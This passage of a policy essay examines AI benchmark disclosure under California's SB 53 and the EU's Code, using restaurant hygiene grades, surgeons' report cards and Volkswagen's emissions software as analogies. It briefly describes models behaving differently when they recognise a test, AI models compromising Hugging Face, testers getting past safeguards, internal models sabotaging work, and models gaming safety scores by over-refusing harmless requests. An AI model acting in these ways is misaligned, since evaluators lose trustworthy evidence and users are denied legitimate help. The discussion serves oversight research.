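The report's list of contributors also shows how small the pool of experts is. Since working on the report, one author has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives developers' confidential summaries, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't discredit its advice, but they suggest that a strict ban on past or future ties to the industry would leave California with few people to do the checking.

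### Whether there is anything to verify

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. An auditor who confirmed such a score would therefore learn very little about the risk.

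She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence first and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy a safety method and see whether it works on their own models. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

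METR tried to work this way when it investigated how OpenAI models had compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. It published an appendix on its methods but didn't release its prompts or code. Cotra admits that readers still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she thinks they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions.

METR would benefit if companies paid more attention to outside investigations, but the argument is still strong. It applies much less to individual scores. "The model solved 20% of these 200 tasks, with ten attempts each and this scaffold" is precise enough to check today, and a template, a set of transcripts or a rerun could each show that it is wrong. "The model poses a low risk" is too vague to check in the same way. The developer in the hacking example could have made a claim like that somewhat easier to check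 by saying before the test what score would make it add safeguards. An evaluator could then have checked both the score and whether the company had kept to its own rule.

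## What disclosure changes in practice

Even a perfectly accurate score reduces risk only if someone acts on it and the developer then changes its model or its conduct in response.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, the economists Jin and Leslie (2003) explain this process using restaurants. Restaurant owners know much more than their customers about how clean their kitchens are, so keeping a kitchen clean earns them little. If customers can see the difference, they move to cleaner restaurants, and a dirty one will improve if cleaning costs less than the business it would otherwise lose.

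In theory, disclosure might not require a law. Suppose five restaurants have hygiene scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and customers assume that any restaurant hiding its score has the average score of those that do. The best restaurant publishes, because customers would otherwise assume it scored 70. The other four now average 65, so the restaurant with 80 publishes too. This continues until only the worst restaurant hides its score, and customers can infer that it is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. It depends on customers being able to verify the scores without effort or expense, which they can't do with most AI benchmarks. AI developers also use different tests and settings, so a missing score doesn't necessarily mean a bad result. A mandatory rule with a standard format would make a missing score easier to interpret.

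### Who could act on a score

Several kinds of reader could put pressure on a developer, but each needs something besides the score.

| Reader | Possible use of a score | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Choose a different model or negotiate a lower price | Results on work like the buyer's own |
| Investor | Judge whether a company's products are falling behind | The company's exposure to lawsuits and new laws |
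| Insurer | Charge more to cover a model that fails more often | Records of how often such failures lead to claims |
| Court | Treat a bad result as evidence that the developer knew of a danger | Evidence that the danger caused the harm |
| Researcher | Look for errors, trends and neglected risks | Test settings and results for each question |
| Regulator | Investigate a model or require safeguards | Legal power and staff who understand the test |

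In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) say that benchmark results may help AI researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. Both have worked on corporate reporting for decades and have ties to Partnership on AI, which recommends fuller company reports. They are probably right about most investors, but they seem too pessimistic about policymakers at agencies with technical staff, such as the EU's AI Office.

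Buyers have little reason to act on the gravest risks. A bank that buys a coding model bears the losses from the model's programming mistakes, but strangers would suffer if someone else used the same model to make a biological weapon. Competition for customers could therefore make models more accurate without reducing the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. Regulators and courts, perhaps with help from insurers, would have to apply most of the pressure to reduce those risks.

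### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county responded by introducing grade cards for restaurant windows in January 1998. A restaurant got an A if it scored at least 90 out of 100 in its latest health inspection, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

Jin and Leslie found that customers responded to restaurant hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no detectable effect on its revenue. After display became mandatory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants (nearly $15,000 a year for an average one) and about 0.7% at B-grade restaurants, and fell by about 1% at C-grade ones.

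Average restaurant inspection scores in Los Angeles County rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years that Jin and Leslie studied, but hygiene grade cards account for less than a third of the rise. They estimate that mandatory cards added 4.4 points, while two changes to how inspectors awarded points, one before the cards and one after, added 8.1 and 2.3. Comparing only the averages would overstate the effect of the cards more than threefold. Officials could easily make the same mistake with AI if a benchmark's grader changed in the year a disclosure law took effect.

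The study's most famous finding was that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that people had cited this figure in 61% of debates over adopting restaurant grades elsewhere. They collected hospital records going back to 1983 and concluded that the finding doesn't hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before the cards were introduced, and admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect".

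In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) still find a pronounced fall compared with central and northern California, but not a statistically significant one compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the end of a regional outbreak is a simpler explanation. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand.

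The Los Angeles case suggests that a simple grade, displayed where people make their choice, can change what they buy and how firms score, even if nobody can show that it makes people safer. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurant scores in San Francisco, reports that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and that a prominent warning reduced it by a further 9%. Most AI scores, by contrast, appear in long system cards that few buyers will open.

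County inspectors graded the restaurants, usually on visits at random times, whereas AI developers mostly run their own tests. Even official inspectors can be unreliable. The Transparency Policy Project describes grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors' scores in New York.

### Surgeons' report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania introduced public report cards showing how heart bypass patients fared under particular hospitals or surgeons. Surgeons can improve their results by operating better or by avoiding the patients most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. On average, 2.8% of all 100 patients will die. If the surgeon turns away the 20 high-risk patients, the death rate falls to 1% without any improvement in skill. Statisticians can adjust for how ill the patients are,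 but surgeons may notice signs of risk that the adjustment misses.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied how report cards affected elderly heart patients covered by Medicare, the American public insurance programme. According to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. But hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the cards didn't cover, according to a University of Bristol summary. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run, because costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients.

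An AI developer can improve a safety score by making its model refuse more requests. A model that refuses every question about poison will do well on a test of dangerous requests, but it will also refuse to help a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach. A disclosure rule should therefore require developers to report how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. China's pass marks already cover both rates.

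The researchers found the harm to heart patients because they had records of patients at risk of needing surgery, whether or not they got it. Nobody keeps comparable records of what happens to people after a chatbot refuses to help them, so the same kind of harm from AI disclosure could go unnoticed.

### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully in the laboratory and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them on the road. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A buyer who compared official emissions results would have been misled in Volkswagen's favour.

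The AI equivalent of the road test is to measure how a model behaves with real users and compare the result with its benchmark score. A developer could check a random sample of conversations, with suitable privacy protections, and report whether harmful answers were more common than in the benchmark.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat on emissions tests, so investigators could look for the instructions and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test without anyone at the company intending it. Investigators would then have no such instructions to find, and a ban on cheating wouldn't prevent the behaviour.

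### What AI developers publish

Before the new laws took effect, AI companies were becoming less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 criteria, from training data to the effects of their products. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall is due to changes in the index. The researchers revised the criteria and added companies new to the index, such as xAI. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score much higher. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but didn't in 2025.

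Companies scored higher for disclosure about testing than for disclosure about many other subjects. They tended to publish results for both abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The index came out before SB 53 took effect and before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for models, so it can't show whether those laws work.

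More recent evidence concerns safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say which tests they will run and what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. SB 53 and the EU's Code require them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of such frameworks. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

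Readers would have missed 64% of the changes by that standard. In about half of those cases, the developer's account mentioned the commitment or the general subject but didn't explain the change. For the rest, about 30% of all changes, the account didn't mention the subject at all. Accounts failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

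Zhu also found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. That share is probably a slight overestimate, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. A language model did the first round of coding, and nobody besides Zhu checked it by hand. The difference between weakened and strengthened commitments is more convincing, since it appeared in seven of the eight revisions where Zhu could compare them.

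These omissions aren't necessarily illegal. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a materially changed framework within 30 days and justify the change, but it doesn't require a list of what changed. A change to the framework can alter the consequences of a benchmark score. If a developer raises its danger threshold from 50% to 70%, a model that scores 60% no longer needs extra safeguards, and a reader who sees only the score won't know why. A law could fix this by requiring developers to publish a marked-up copy of each revision, as Anthropic already does for its main framework.

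Disclosure under SB 53 can also lead to no action. ARI points out that the law doesn't require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found, and that a developer can drop a safety commitment just by publishing a new policy.

### How companies respond to outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, is the most direct study of whether developers act on published test results. Researchers at the centre collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026 and looked for public evidence that a company or government had responded.

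| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about advanced models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that might indicate a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate company response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |
| Adverse findings that policymakers took up | 40 |
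| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 |

86% of the significant-risk findings had no adequate public response. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and the company said publicly that the finding had prompted it. A company that quietly fixed the problem would therefore appear in the table as not having responded.

Companies sometimes act on such findings. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe how Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers attack unreleased versions of their safeguards. The testers found several ways past them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. But the companies had invited the testers, so they may have been unusually willing to listen.

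Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has quietly fixed a problem or left it alone, so a regulator could require developers to respond publicly to every serious finding within a fixed time. A developer might say what it had changed, or explain why it thought the finding was wrong. This would take little work, given that there were roughly 180 significant-risk findings in the past three and a half years. The Belfer Center also suggests formal follow-up, as already exists for food, drugs and transport.

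*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that even companies' own test results will affect their safeguards or release decisions much. Anthropic's extra safeguards on the general-use version of Mythos 5.1 are some evidence against this. But Anthropic was acting on its own tests, and might have done so without publishing anything.

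Singer, Ziosi and colleagues instead defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. By that standard, the law could succeed even if no company changes its behaviour in the first few years. But legislators would eventually have to act on what they learn, and the record so far is not encouraging, with one binding action from 211 adverse findings.

### When the rule doesn't match its purpose

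*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three common fallacies in laws that make developers disclose their training data. Its arguments don't all apply equally well to benchmarks.

The first problem is a specification gap, meaning that the required disclosure can't achieve the law's purpose. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a general summary of their training datasets. A novelist can't tell from a summary whether a developer used a particular book. The novelist would need a way to ask about that book and get a yes or no.

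The summaries SB 53 requires can also be too vague to show whether a model is dangerous. This is a strong objection to vague rules, but legislators can write more specific ones by first identifying the decision they want readers to make, then working out what information readers would need to make it.

The second problem is that the law requires more than anyone checks. This is particularly serious for training data, because a model may have learned from a text without repeating it, so outsiders can't reliably confirm what the developer used. Benchmark scores are easier to check, since an evaluator with suitable access can rerun the test. Enforcement is therefore less of a problem for benchmark scores, provided that somebody pays for the checking and has the legal power to get access.

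The third is an impact gap, in which companies comply but neither their behaviour nor public understanding changes. The Belfer Center's findings suggest this may be the most serious problem for benchmarks. A score can be clear and correct and still have no consequences, so a disclosure rule probably needs to specify who must respond to a bad score.

### Models in use before their release

The main reports required by SB 53 and the EU's Code are due by the time a model is released, but a company may already have used the model internally for months. The model might have been writing the company's code, producing training data or testing other models. If it sabotaged that work or gave an employee dangerous help, a report at release would come too late. A release deadline also encourages rushed testing, because every extra day of testing delays the product.

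Charnock and colleagues propose that developers also report on the models they use internally. After each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner, developers would disclose scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research. They would also report how long the models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. That information may be more useful than the scores, because a model of moderate ability can do more damage if nobody checks its work.

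Companies fairly object that such reports could reveal their plans to competitors and perhaps push those competitors to move faster. Charnock and colleagues would let companies give sensitive details to regulators in confidence and publish only a general account, or publish the details after a delay. California's confidential summaries of internal risks could serve this purpose, but the law would have to specify their contents more precisely.

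Under a 90-day schedule, new models can still be judged by an old model's results for up to three months, unless the company decides that an update is major. That could be too long when abilities improve as quickly as Moonshot's hacking scores did between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

A rule that named particular benchmarks could quickly become outdated. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues suggested SWE-bench Pro as one of the tests, and three months later OpenAI stopped recommending it. A rule that named the ability to be tested and let an agency choose the benchmark would last longer.

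### Training for the disclosed tests

Developers will work hardest on whatever they have to publish. Leslie raised this concern about his own research, warning that if American health insurers received similar grades, they might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria weren't ideal (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

Targeting a published score is a problem only if firms can raise it without improving what the test is supposed to measure. In Los Angeles, restaurant inspectors deducted five points for food kept at the wrong temperature, five for badly washed utensils and three for signs of cockroaches. An owner who fixed these things purely to get an A would still have had a cleaner restaurant. But training a model on a safety benchmark's own requests may raise its score without making it safer on other requests.

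Benchmarks differ in how much training for them improves the ability they are meant to measure. Training a model for a test made up of varied, realistic programming tasks will probably make it better at programming. Training it for a fixed set of multiple-choice questions is much less likely to do so. Held-out tests reduce the problem, though developers may still neglect abilities and dangers that no required test covers.

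### Who chooses the tests

A required benchmark would also give power to whoever selects it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that benchmarks already direct money, prestige and research towards the laboratories that can afford to win them. It also cites a study of 20 question-and-answer benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. A model could do well on such a test and still work badly for people elsewhere.

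A private tool can become an unofficial standard. For example, RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark, relies on a scoring service called Perspective to decide which answers are hateful or toxic. Researchers have found biases in that service, and its operator plans to shut it down. If a law required the benchmark, one company's definition of toxic language would become part of the law, and the test would stop working when the company closed the service.

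Benchmarks can separate strong models from weak ones, and they have shown that some models help with serious crimes. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they say that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and exclude outsiders. Their concern about power is still justified, but that power remains if the law doesn't specify tests, because developers then choose the tests themselves and know in advance which ones their models will pass.

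A regulator could give more people a say in which tests it requires by publishing its reasons for each test and inviting objections from small developers and from people the models affect. It could also let developers submit additional results if they think a required test is misleading. Large companies would still have the most staff to send to consultations, so the regulator might need to pay independent researchers to take part.
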